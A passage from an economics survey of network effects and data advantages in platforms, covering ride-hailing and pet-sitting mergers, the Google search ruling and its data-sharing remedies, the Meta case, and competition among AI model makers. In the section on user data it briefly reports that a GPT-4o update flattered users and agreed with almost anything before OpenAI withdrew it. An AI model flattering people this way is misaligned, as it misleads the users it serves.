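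How much riders gained is less clear. They had more bikes to choose from, but ofo's average revenue per trip rose by 0.041 yuan, about 4 per cent of the one-yuan list price, as it gave away fewer free rides. Investors were also investing up to $4 billion in total in the industry at the time, so the expansion may not show what two companies would do once they had to make a profit.

### How an extra platform can raise the price

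Tan and Zhou (2021) showed that network effects can make prices rise when another platform enters. Ekmekci, White and Wu (2025), in *Platform Competition and Interoperability*, call this a "perverse pattern" and extend the result to markets where people can choose not to use any platform.

Tan and Zhou considered identical platforms competing for a fixed number of users. Each user a platform wins makes it more attractive to its other users, so it offers a discount to win more of them. When another platform enters, competition reduces the ordinary markup, but each platform now has fewer users who would benefit from a newcomer, so the discount shrinks too. In one version of the model with n platforms,

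price = cost + 4n/(n − 1) − g/(n − 1).

The second term is the ordinary markup in dollars, and the last term is the discount. Each user gets g dollars more value from a platform that everyone uses than from one with no other users. The next table shows the effect of a third platform entering a market with two.

| | Weak network effect (g = $2) | Strong network effect (g = $6) |
|---|---|---|
| Price above cost, two platforms | $6.00 | $2.00 |
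| Price above cost, three platforms | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| User's gain from wider choice | $1.62 | $1.62 |
| User's loss from smaller networks | $0.33 | $1.00 |
| Change in average user's surplus | +$2.29 | −$0.38 |

(The figures come from solving the model with logit demand, a standard description of how tastes vary.)

The third platform helps users, as added competition usually does, when the network effect is weak. When the effect is strong, the discount falls from $6 to $3 while the markup falls only from $8 to $6, so the price rises by $1. Users also have fewer people on their own platform, and the wider choice doesn't make up for the higher price and smaller network. In that case, a merger of two of the three platforms would benefit users if the merged platform was as good as each of the old ones and still faced an equal rival.

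Real platforms are rarely equal. Ekmekci and colleagues found that entry can strengthen a dominant platform because it divides the remaining users among more small rivals, which then have less reason to offer discounts. They also found that a merger between two small platforms can weaken the leader. In their model, interoperability, which lets users of one platform reach users of another, reduces the leader's dominance and usually lowers prices.

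### Uber and Lyft in New York

Separate ride-hailing networks waste drivers' time. A passenger who opens Lyft may wait for a distant car while an idle Uber driver is parked outside. In *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (2024), Rosaia measured this waste in New York and simulated two ways to reduce it.

For two months in 2019, Rosaia repeatedly requested prices and waiting times from the two companies' systems across a dense grid of locations, and tracked the idle cars nearby. Drivers spent 53 per cent of their working time carrying passengers. Many worked for both companies, but they were available on both apps at once for less than 5 per cent of their idle time. The apps made it difficult to use both at once, and the companies gave bonuses to drivers who stayed with them.

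Rosaia estimated that waiting times are proportional to the density of idle drivers raised to the power −0.67, so doubling the density cuts the wait by 37 per cent. Rosaia reports a cut of about half, which doesn't match this formula. The simulations combine this estimate with estimates of how passengers and drivers respond to prices and waiting times.

| Change from today's two separate networks | Merger | Two companies sharing idle drivers |
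|---|---|---|
| Fares | +4.2% | −1.2% |
| Waiting time | −9.4% | −9.9% |
| Drivers on the road | −10.0% | −7.5% |
| Riders' surplus ($m a year) | −82 | +56 |
| Companies' profits ($m a year) | +155 | +43 |
| Total surplus ($m a year) | +72 | +100 |

A merger of Uber and Lyft would increase total surplus but hurt riders, because the merged company would keep the savings and raise fares. If the companies stayed separate but could both send rides to any idle driver (interoperability), riders would wait less and pay slightly less. The published version of the paper gives similar estimates, in which riders lose $77 million a year from a merger and gain $63 million from interoperability.

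On both consumer surplus and total surplus, the three arrangements rank in the same order as in the example of one map or five.

The effects vary across the city. Cars in southern Manhattan are already so close together that combining the networks hardly shortens the wait, so the main effect on riders there is higher fares. On the outskirts, where the nearest available car may be far away, a merger saves more driving and raises fares less. Bryan and Gans reached a related conclusion in a theoretical paper. In their model, either monopoly or competition can be better for society, depending on the city's density, who uses several apps, and how much society loses from idle cars compared with passengers' waiting.

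These results come from simulations, and the merger's benefit to society depends on how strongly the companies pursue profit. Rosaia inferred from their fares that they charge less than would maximize their profit. If they did maximize profit, a merger would reduce total surplus by $295 million a year. The finding that shared drivers help riders depends much less on this assumption.

Sharing raises the two companies' combined profits, but they might not both agree to it. Uber had about three quarters of the trips, and a market leader can prefer to keep networks incompatible even when connecting them would produce an overall gain.

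### Why the outcomes differ

When DogVacay closed, some users lost a service they preferred. Rosaia's merger simulation leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes that passengers can still choose between two apps while one company manages all the drivers. If the company closed the Lyft app, some riders would lose more than the $82 million a year suggests. Bike riders have little reason to prefer one company, since someone in a hurry will take whichever bike is closest.

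Platform mergers are harder to carry out when customers hire the same provider repeatedly. A dog owner wants the sitter who already knows the dog, so gains little from a longer list of unfamiliar sitters. Farronato and colleagues expected these repeat relationships to matter even more for childcare and less for ride-hailing, where passengers rarely get the same driver twice.

A merger adds less when users already multi-home, meaning they use both platforms. If every sitter were on both platforms, an owner could reach all of them through either one. Only 3 per cent of owners and 8 per cent of sitters had used both, so there was still much to gain from combining them. In China, riders had already connected the two bike networks by installing both apps, so Mobike's entry enlarged the network available to ofo's customers instead of splitting it.

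Other rivals also affect where people go after a merger. Pal (2026), in *To Combine or Not*, used email receipts to follow people who ordered food through Postmates, which Uber bought in December 2020. Postmates' share of their food-delivery spending fell by 40 percentage points compared with a forecast from earlier trends. Uber's own service, UberEats, gained only 20 points, and most of the rest went to its competitors Grubhub (10.5 points) and DoorDash (7.5 points).

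The share fell by 60 percentage points among people who had used only Postmates and by 36 among those who also used other apps. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because people who already split their spending had less to move. The forecast is uncertain, since it relies on 18 months of receipts, half of them from the pandemic.

Price effects differed across markets. Rover's commission stayed on its earlier path, ofo's revenue per trip rose when a competitor arrived, and Rosaia predicted higher fares after a merger. In *Digital Media Mergers*, Katz and Allcott (2025) simulated separating Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, and found that users would see more ads. Advertisers would gain, while users and the platforms would lose.

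### More users nearby is not the same as more data

The studies of pet-sitting, bikes and ride-hailing measure the benefit of having more sitters, bikes or cars nearby, but not the benefit of data-enabled learning. Pal measured where customers went and did not estimate either benefit.

The Rover study would probably have missed an improvement from data. If Rover had used DogVacay's booking records to improve its search ranking, owners everywhere could have benefited, including those in areas where Rover was already dominant. The researchers used those areas as the baseline for the others, so an improvement shared by all of them would not have shown up in the comparison. Rosaia's simulations also leave out improvements from data, because they combine the two companies' drivers without improving either company's software.

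A service can also keep learning from users' data after they leave, whereas owners can no longer book a sitter who has left a platform. For example, a map company that bought a rival could still learn from records of old trips even if all the rival's drivers left, although it would lose their live traffic reports.

Someone with two bike apps can choose from both fleets, but using two map apps doesn't combine their data. If a driver uses one on weekdays and another at weekends, each app gets data to improve its service only from the trips she makes with it.

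Closing a service harms the people who prefer it, whatever the source of its network effect. A map company that buys a rival could avoid that harm by keeping both apps open while combining their data. Drivers would keep their choice of map and might get better forecasts, but one company would decide how many ads both apps showed. Farronato and colleagues mention Google Maps and Waze as apps that stayed open under one owner.

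## 2019 to 2026: courts and regulators respond to data advantages

A merger gives competition authorities an obvious moment to step in, but Google became dominant in search without buying a major search rival. In 2019, three expert reports considered what governments should do about leads gained without such a purchase.

*Unlocking Digital Competition*, a report for the British government by a panel that the economist Jason Furman chaired, argued that a lack of data can keep newcomers out of digital markets. It proposed a regulator that could make large companies open up their data where competition required it and privacy allowed. *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, which Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer wrote for the European Commission, was more cautious. They wanted authorities to ask in each case whether a rival needed the data. They also doubted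 that competition law was the right tool when a firm wanted a dominant company's data for an unrelated purpose, such as training AI.

*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) quotes the Crémer report's remark that companies increasingly compete as "ecosystems", or families of connected products. The third report, from the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago, emphasized habit, because people rarely change default settings and a newcomer may therefore never get the users it needs to learn from.

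### What the court found against Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine in the industry, but he found that it had broken the law by signing contracts to pay Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the exclusive default.

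The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) gives one side's account of the case but quotes the ruling's findings at length. About half of American searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount that would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect.

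Mehta described a loop in which more searches bring more data, better results, more users and more advertising revenue, which then pays for the next default contracts. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a lead in data can reinforce itself without any misconduct. Google's loop also included the contracts, which were conduct the court could prohibit.

The contracts affected both existing and potential rivals. Neeva, a subscription search engine co-founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60 per cent of queries from its own index but closed within four years, partly because it couldn't get good distribution. Apple could build a search engine, but Google paid it $20 billion in 2022, and Mehta found that such payments discouraged Apple from entering the market.

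Mehta's findings on quality relied partly on a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. That is evidence of market power under the usual test for free services. Google could also raise the price of text ads by 5 to 15 per cent at a time. Mehta found no evidence that competition for default contracts had led search engines to improve.

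The ruling does not establish how much better search would have been without the contracts, because the plaintiffs had to show only that Google's conduct reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly. The ruling is therefore compatible with Allcott and colleagues' estimate that Google's data would improve Bing only slightly. Mehta also found that a little extra data helps a search engine most when it has very little, which fits the evidence of diminishing returns.

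### What Google has to share

Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025 and issued the final order in December. The government had asked for a sale of Google's Chrome browser and a ban on payments for default placement. Mehta rejected both, but limited default contracts to one year and ordered Google to help its competitors directly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets these terms:

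| What Google supplies | Contents | How often | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index data | Web addresses, when Google first saw and last visited each page, a spam score and a device label | Once | Marginal cost |
| User data | Data behind two systems called GLUE and RankEmbed | At least twice | Marginal cost |
| Search results | Ranked links, maps, images and other features | Live, under a five-year licence | No worse than other customers' terms |
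| Text ads | The ads Google supplies to other sites | Live, under a five-year licence | No worse than other customers' terms |

Google has to share the data behind GLUE and RankEmbed, but not the algorithms. GLUE draws on records of what people searched for and how they responded to the results. RankEmbed is an AI model that helps rank pages. In his September opinion, Mehta noted that RankEmbed gave better results than earlier ranking models, particularly for rare queries, even though Google trained it on a hundredth of the data they needed. Better technology can therefore replace some data, although RankEmbed is still trained on data from Google's users.

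A qualified competitor must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must renew its certification every year. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that a company might otherwise obtain the data and then abandon its plans. Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble renewing.

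OpenAI qualifies because the order covers AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta considered chatbots a threat to Google's dominance in search and wanted to stop Google from dominating chatbots too. The Crémer report expressed doubt about sharing data for AI uses unrelated to the dominant firm's market, but a chatbot that answers questions competes with search.

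### The appeals

Google gave notice of its appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It argues that it won its position through "competition on the merits", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported. The federal government and a group of states filed their own appeals in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). They still want the ban on payments but no longer seek the sale of Chrome.

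In May, Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal because data sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had not scheduled a hearing by 21 October, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that the two sides also disagree about how to carry out the order.

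Many of those who filed briefs have money at stake. Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI could receive Google's data, while Apple, Samsung and Mozilla receive payments from Google. Academic economists, including Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, have also filed briefs. Amelia Fletcher, a member of Furman's panel, and Fiona Scott Morton, who led the Stigler committee's work on market structure, signed a brief supporting the government.

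### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large "gatekeeper" companies without requiring proof that they broke competition law. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give other search engines access to its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must anonymize any personal data. Unlike the American order, the Act allows Google to charge more than marginal cost and has no six-year limit.

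In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do under Article 6(11), with a six-month timetable. The issues were which data to share, how to anonymize it, what conditions to attach and whether AI chatbot providers could receive it. The last question is harder in Europe because the article gives "online search engines" the right to the data. A narrow reading would help Bing but exclude a chatbot that answers the same questions, while a wide reading could give search data to companies that want it mainly to train AI for other purposes.

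In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, where it handles more than 90 per cent of British searches. The designation covers the AI answers within Google's search service but not its separate Gemini assistant. It lets the authority impose rules on Google's conduct but doesn't accuse Google of wrongdoing. The first rules it proposed, in January 2026, covered fair ranking, choice screens, publishers' control over their content, and data portability, which lets users take their own data elsewhere.

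A rival search engine can learn little about what other people want from one person's history, so data portability creates a useful pool only if many users move their data. Shared, anonymized search logs cover far more people but leave out each person's history, so a rival might need both to learn as Google does.

Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that regulators overlook how data moves between services when they designate them individually, as Britain does. The Digital Markets Act deals with this more directly by banning gatekeepers from combining personal data across their services without users' consent.

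### Turning shared logs into useful data

Sharing search data is meant to create competition. Each company could learn from everyone's searches and still compete for users with better ranking, fewer ads or stronger privacy. This only works if the data remains useful after anonymization and the companies that receive it invest in their own products.

Removing names from search logs isn't enough to protect people's privacy. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters used the searches to identify a woman in Georgia. Rare searches are especially risky because someone may type her own name next to an illness.

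One solution is to share only queries that many people have entered. Google's programme for complying with Article 6(11) left out queries that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered in 13 months. DuckDuckGo, which wants fuller data, said this removed about 99 per cent of queries. The threshold must have removed a much smaller share of searches, because people enter popular queries so often. But Cliqz needed more data mainly for rare queries, so a strict threshold removes most of the data that small search engines need.

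The American order lets the government and a committee of technical experts decide how to anonymize the data. The court can consider how useful the anonymized data is when it decides how often Google must share it. Competitors could also train their ranking models on fuller data inside a secure facility and take away only the trained model. That would expose fewer raw searches, although the model might still reveal some of its training data.

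Even with safeguards, Mehta expected the data to contain highly sensitive information about individuals. Google (2025) argued in a court brief that letting competitors resell or share the data would violate users' privacy and defeat the purpose of the remedy. Google also has a commercial interest in limiting who gets the data. Mehta banned resale and sharing but let competitors ask for exceptions, for example to work with a partner on a new search product.

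A writer for AEI, a free-market think tank, asked how the court would stop competitors from free-riding on Google's work. The risk is greatest with finished search results, which a company could put its own name on without building anything. The order therefore lets a competitor use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its American searches in the first year, and for a smaller share each year after. Raw logs carry less risk because a company has to build its own ranking system to use them.

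Sharing might also weaken Google's incentive to collect data. ITIF (2025), a think tank whose donors have included Google, welcomed the decision not to break Google up but suggested that Mehta's reasoning on data sharing was flawed. The concern about incentives is stronger for Google's web index than for clicks, which Google would record anyway to run its own service. Finding and revisiting billions of web pages costs money, so a company that repeatedly had to hand over its index might do less of it.

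Mehta limited this risk by ordering a single snapshot of the index. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose director signed the same brief as Fletcher and Scott Morton, warned that cutting back the government's proposals could make data sharing ineffective. For instance, the government had asked for measures of each page's popularity and quality, but the order provides only a spam score. A newcomer will therefore learn which pages exist but will have to work out which to visit first.

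In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticized the court for leaving Google intact. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

### When limits on data help consumers

*Digital Ecosystems and Data Regulation* (Rhodes, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) models a company that sells products in many markets and faces a different specialist in each. Google, for example, competes with DuckDuckGo in search and OpenAI in chatbots. In each market, the two firms choose their prices and how much to invest in quality. Only the company with many products can use data from each market to improve its products in the others.

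Raising quality by q costs a firm q²/(2η), so a high η means the firm is good at innovating. A firm with more customers invests more because more people will pay for the improvement. It also keeps its prices low because each sale brings data that makes its other products more attractive.

Under a ban on using data across markets, the specialists gain customers and invest more, but they also raise their prices. The large company invests less, and it may not cut its prices to compensate, because extra customers no longer bring it useful data. Rhodes and colleagues found that consumers gain only if the specialists are good enough at innovating. If firms competed on price alone, the ban would always hurt consumers. They also argued that breaking up the company would have similar effects.

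If the company must instead share its data for free, prices and investment change in similar ways, but consumers do better because the data improves both firms' products. Consumers can still be worse off than with no rule, because the large company has less reason to charge low prices.

The next table illustrates these results with a simplified version of the model. Products cost nothing to supply. Users' tastes are spread evenly, from those who would pay $10 more for the large company's product to those who would pay $10 more for the specialist's. If the large company served every user, cross-market data would make its products worth $6 more. Its own η is 6.

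| Specialists' η | Large company's share, no rule | Share under either rule | Change in surplus per user, data-use ban | Change in surplus per user, free sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 50% | −$4.28 | −$1.28 |
| 18 | 50% | 33% | −$1.72 | +$0.28 |
| 27 | 20% | 11% | +$0.35 | +$1.01 |

In the first row, either rule leads the specialists to add $1 of quality and raise their price by $3.33, while the large company cuts quality by $1 and raises its price by 67 cents. Consumers lose even though concentration falls. In the last row, the ban helps consumers because the specialists add $2.40 of quality and raise their price by only $1.78, but the large company had only a fifth of the market before the ban. Free sharing starts to help once the specialists' η exceeds about 16, when the large company still has slightly more than half the market.

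Payment for the data can remove this drawback. Suppose that, in the first row, the specialists together pay $2.40 for the data from each of the large company's users. The company then wants more users so that it can sell their data, so it charges $8.60 instead of the $10 it would charge under free sharing. Consumers are about 25 cents better off than with no rule, and the specialists are still willing to buy. Rhodes and colleagues proved that such a payment scheme exists in their model. This result favours Europe's "fair and reasonable" price over America's marginal cost, if regulators can find the right price. But the American court chose marginal cost because it didn't want Google to profit from data it had gained through illegal contracts.

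Specialists could also pool their data with one another, but this can leave them worse off. In the first row, for example, if the pooled data were as useful as the large company's, the large company would cut its price from $9.33 to $6 to keep customers and their data out of the pool. The specialists' share would fall from 33 to 25 per cent.

These results apply only loosely to search, where users see ads instead of paying. Google may have less room to respond to a sharing rule by changing how many ads it shows, and Hagiu and Wright's model suggests that users of a free service have no introductory discount to lose. The model also assumes that a specialist stays in every market. If a sharing rule kept a good specialist from closing, consumers might gain more than the table indicates.

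### A network that didn't keep TikTok out

In November 2025, James Boasberg, a judge on the same court as Mehta, rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly. The agency wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It had argued that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and that network effects protected it because people join the apps their friends use.

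Boasberg found that people no longer used Meta's apps mainly to see what their friends posted. Friends' posts took up only 17 per cent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram. Much of the rest went on videos from strangers, selected by an algorithm, as on TikTok. Users' networks of friends therefore gave Meta little protection against rivals such as TikTok, which could attract users without them.

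The court also looked at what people did when an app became unavailable. When India banned TikTok in 2020, for example, people there spent more time on Meta's apps. Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and that including TikTok alone was enough to defeat the FTC's case. The agency had to prove Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial, so any power it had when it bought Instagram in 2012 wasn't enough.

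The FTC also argued that Meta had made its apps worse by showing more ads and fewer posts from friends. Boasberg wasn't persuaded that quality had fallen overall, since the apps had also gained features and many users evidently liked the videos. People who mainly wanted to see their friends' posts may still have been worse off because, as in Spence's analysis of quality, a change that attracts some users can harm others who stay.

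TikTok could also learn quickly. Somebody who watches 15-second videos for an hour provides 240 signals about what holds her attention, whereas months may pass before a second person enters a rare query into a search engine. Hagiu and Wright found that data protects an incumbent less when a newcomer can learn fast. But TikTok's owner, ByteDance, already had a successful video app in China and had bought Musical.ly, an app popular with American teenagers, so TikTok's success doesn't show that a small company could have done the same.

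The ruling also does not show that consumers benefited from Meta's purchases, since an independent Instagram might have competed with Facebook for years before TikTok arrived. The FTC has appealed. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, has urged the appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

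## 2022 to 2026: chatbots and other AI models

A new chatbot can be useful to its first customer, whereas a new traffic map can't report traffic until drivers join. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had already trained the underlying model, mostly on text from the web. By March 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to PPC Land. Smaller companies may find it very hard to catch up if those users' conversations improve ChatGPT's answers for everybody else. Otherwise, OpenAI still has a famous name and many customers, but no network effect.

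### What companies learn from their users

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from the public web, where any company can copy it. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, note that one free collection, Common Crawl, covers 50 billion web pages, and that companies can license or buy more data. This comes close to pooled data. A company doesn't get more of it by winning another customer. A newcomer with enough money can also buy access to news articles, unless a publisher has signed an exclusive deal. Users affect the shared supply of text when they publish what chatbots write, but any harm to future training falls on every developer.

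Each chatbot company has only its own users' conversations, which show what people ask for and where they have to correct the answer. OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, previously did not train on them by default, but in August 2025 it began asking consumers for permission. Both companies leave business customers' data out of training by default, so they learn little from much of the most valuable professional work.

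In web search, size helped mainly with rare queries. A language model depends less on past examples of the same request, because it can apply what it learned from one wording to another. Google's RankEmbed had already shown this in search.

Users also rate answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI later said it had begun using these ratings as an extra training signal. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite the episode as a sign that the returns to user data diminish and probably turn negative at some point. It is better evidence that ratings can measure the wrong thing, because people like praise however many ratings a company collects. A company that used ratings to find factual errors might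 still benefit from collecting more ratings.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that user data has lost its importance because developers now rely on reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question or a piece of code.
2. The model makes many attempts.
3. The developer adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts.

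A developer can produce this kind of data without customers if it has engineers to design the problems and computers to run the attempts. Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant", but say it could matter again for work that a computer can't simulate or check. For example, a model might have to learn an electrician's job by watching video and directing somebody's hands.

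Customers already provide such checks for some products. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, described how it trains its autocomplete feature on whether programmers accept its suggestions. It said the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them, so the total number accepted stayed about the same. Cursor handled more than 400 million autocomplete requests a day and needed about two hours to collect the data for another round of training. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need more than a week to collect as much.

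This is across-user learning, and more users speed it up. Goldstein and Salib's claim therefore fits mathematics better than it fits products whose quality depends on users' judgement. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, also thinks user data matters. Its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) lists user data among the ways established companies improve their answers, and describes access to data as an especially high barrier for general-purpose and news chatbots. For professional tools, a customer's own files might replace user data. According to *AI agents*, the authority's English summary of the opinion, rivals cannot reasonably replicate the usage data of large companies that also own search engines, phones or office software.

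None of this evidence shows how much a general chatbot improves when it gains another hundred million users. Measuring that would require an experiment like the one with Cliqz.

### A chatbot that remembers you

In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on what a user had said in earlier chats. This is within-user learning, which creates a switching cost.

Suppose a chatbot's memory of a subscriber is worth $5 a month to her, and a rival would need three months to build an equally useful one. Switching costs her at most $15, so a rival that charges $20 a month could win her over with one free month. But if the chatbot also handles her email, calendar and shopping, its memory might be worth $50 a month and take a rival a year to rebuild, so switching could cost her up to $600.

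The second case is becoming more relevant as chatbots turn into agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The Autorité de la concurrence found that many people use several AI services side by side, which limits lock-in, but that moving a history from one service to another remains difficult, even with the tools some companies have built for this. Using two chatbots also splits a person's history between them, so people have more reason to settle on one as memory becomes more useful.

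### Can one company supply everybody more cheaply?

Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned early, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, that the cost of computing could also tip the market. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a large company can spread the cost over more customers. One general model can also write code, translate and answer questions, which spreads the cost over more products. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expected these advantages to concentrate the market for the most capable models, with intense competition among less capable ones.

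A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly. They estimate that training a leading model costs perhaps $1 billion and running it for ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion. They compare these costs with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. The next table is based on these rough figures and the assumption that running costs rise in proportion to use.

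| Company's share of the market | Training ($bn) | Running ($bn) | Cost per user, compared with a single supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5.0 | |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | +17% |
| 25% | 1 | 1.25 | +50% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | +150% |
| 10%, using a free model | 0 | 0.5 | −17% |

Strictly speaking, on these figures this is a natural monopoly, because each company that trains its own model adds $1 billion in costs. But two companies would together spend only 17 per cent more than one. With revenue of $13 billion between them, they could cut prices by almost half and still cover these costs. They also have other costs, especially research, and the leading companies were losing money. As with search data, a few large firms can share the market at little extra cost, while dozens of small ones would add a lot.

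A small company can avoid the expense by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib argue that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen in China match the leading models about six months later, for a fraction of the cost. They say this is possible because the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, and because performance rises slowly with computing power, so a company can get close to the best model on a much smaller budget. For instance, if doubling performance takes a thousand times as much computing power, a tenth of the computing power still gives 79 per cent of the performance.

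Even with the halving, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $600 million to match after a six-month lag. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which cost about $5 million to train and outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. They describe the gap between the two as a year, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 in late 2024, 21 months later. Over that time, the halving rule would have cut $100 million to about $16 million. DeepSeek's own ingenuity may explain the rest of the drop to $5 million, though its figure also left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib's source for the six-month lag is a magazine article from November 2024.

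Followers can also save money by training a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a method called distillation. So a leader that sells its model's answers also supplies its rivals with training data, much as experience spills over between firms in some of Spence's learning-curve models.

### What happened to OpenAI's lead

Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that placed above the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers to the same request. According to the ranking's formula, OpenAI's newest model would have beaten the original GPT-4 about 71 per cent of the time and the best model from fourth-placed Anthropic 58 per cent of the time. Korinek and Vipra compared the market to Bertrand competition, in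 which firms with similar products undercut one another until price is close to cost.

OpenAI had most of the users in those years, but its rivals caught up without that advantage. This is strong evidence against a large network effect at the time. It is weaker evidence about the future, because companies were then improving their models mainly with public text and computing power, whereas agents may learn more from customers' work.

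According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the past three years, the number with a model that no other developer could beat on both quality and price rose from two to eight, and models typically held such a position for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

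Customers haven't necessarily saved that much. AI companies charge businesses by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80 per cent and an agent uses ten times as many, the bill doubles. PPC Land reports an estimate in the French opinion that coordinating a complex task cost an average of $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single answer in 2023, though the customer gets much more for the $1.20.

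Many companies develop AI models, but consumers mostly use products from a few of them. The Autorité found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the worldwide market for AI agents, including chatbots, in May 2026. Even if the three had equal shares, the HHI would be above 2,350, which exceeds the American threshold of 1,800.

### Switching, and using several models

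Businesses that build AI into their own software change models often. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten leading models at the end of the year had only 20 per cent of use four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. The price of matching a leading model from 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models.

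Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models that scored equally well on tests, yet they processed less than 30 per cent of the tokens. Customers evidently value something the tests don't measure, such as reliability or skill at a particular job. This limits how far open-weight models can hold down prices. A downloadable model that is six months behind gives more protection to a customer who needs a translation than to a customer who needs the best available model for programming.

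Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of those firms sent over 90 per cent of their requests to a single model, so they were probably trying out alternatives. This testing may be enough for competition, since a firm that has tested a second model can move to it if its main supplier raises prices.

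OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers may be unusually willing to switch. Ordinary consumers have less reason to compare chatbots, and many come across one in a product they already use. Microsoft puts Copilot in its office software, Google puts Gemini in Android and Meta puts its assistant in WhatsApp. As in web search, these defaults may keep people from trying a rival.

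Abbott and Marar take the success of start-ups as proof that data doesn't keep newcomers out. OpenAI overtook Google in chatbots despite Google's enormous collection of user data, so records from search and email weren't decisive. But this doesn't show how much OpenAI now benefits from its own records of chatbot use. According to figures Abbott and Marar cite from a marketing firm, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which also runs on OpenAI's models, together had 73.9 per cent of chatbot use in December 2025, down only slightly from 74.7 per cent three months earlier.

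Part of this disagreement is about how to define a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar count the cost of data as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be after a regulator intervened. By that definition, a newcomer might fail for lack of data without having faced a barrier to entry.

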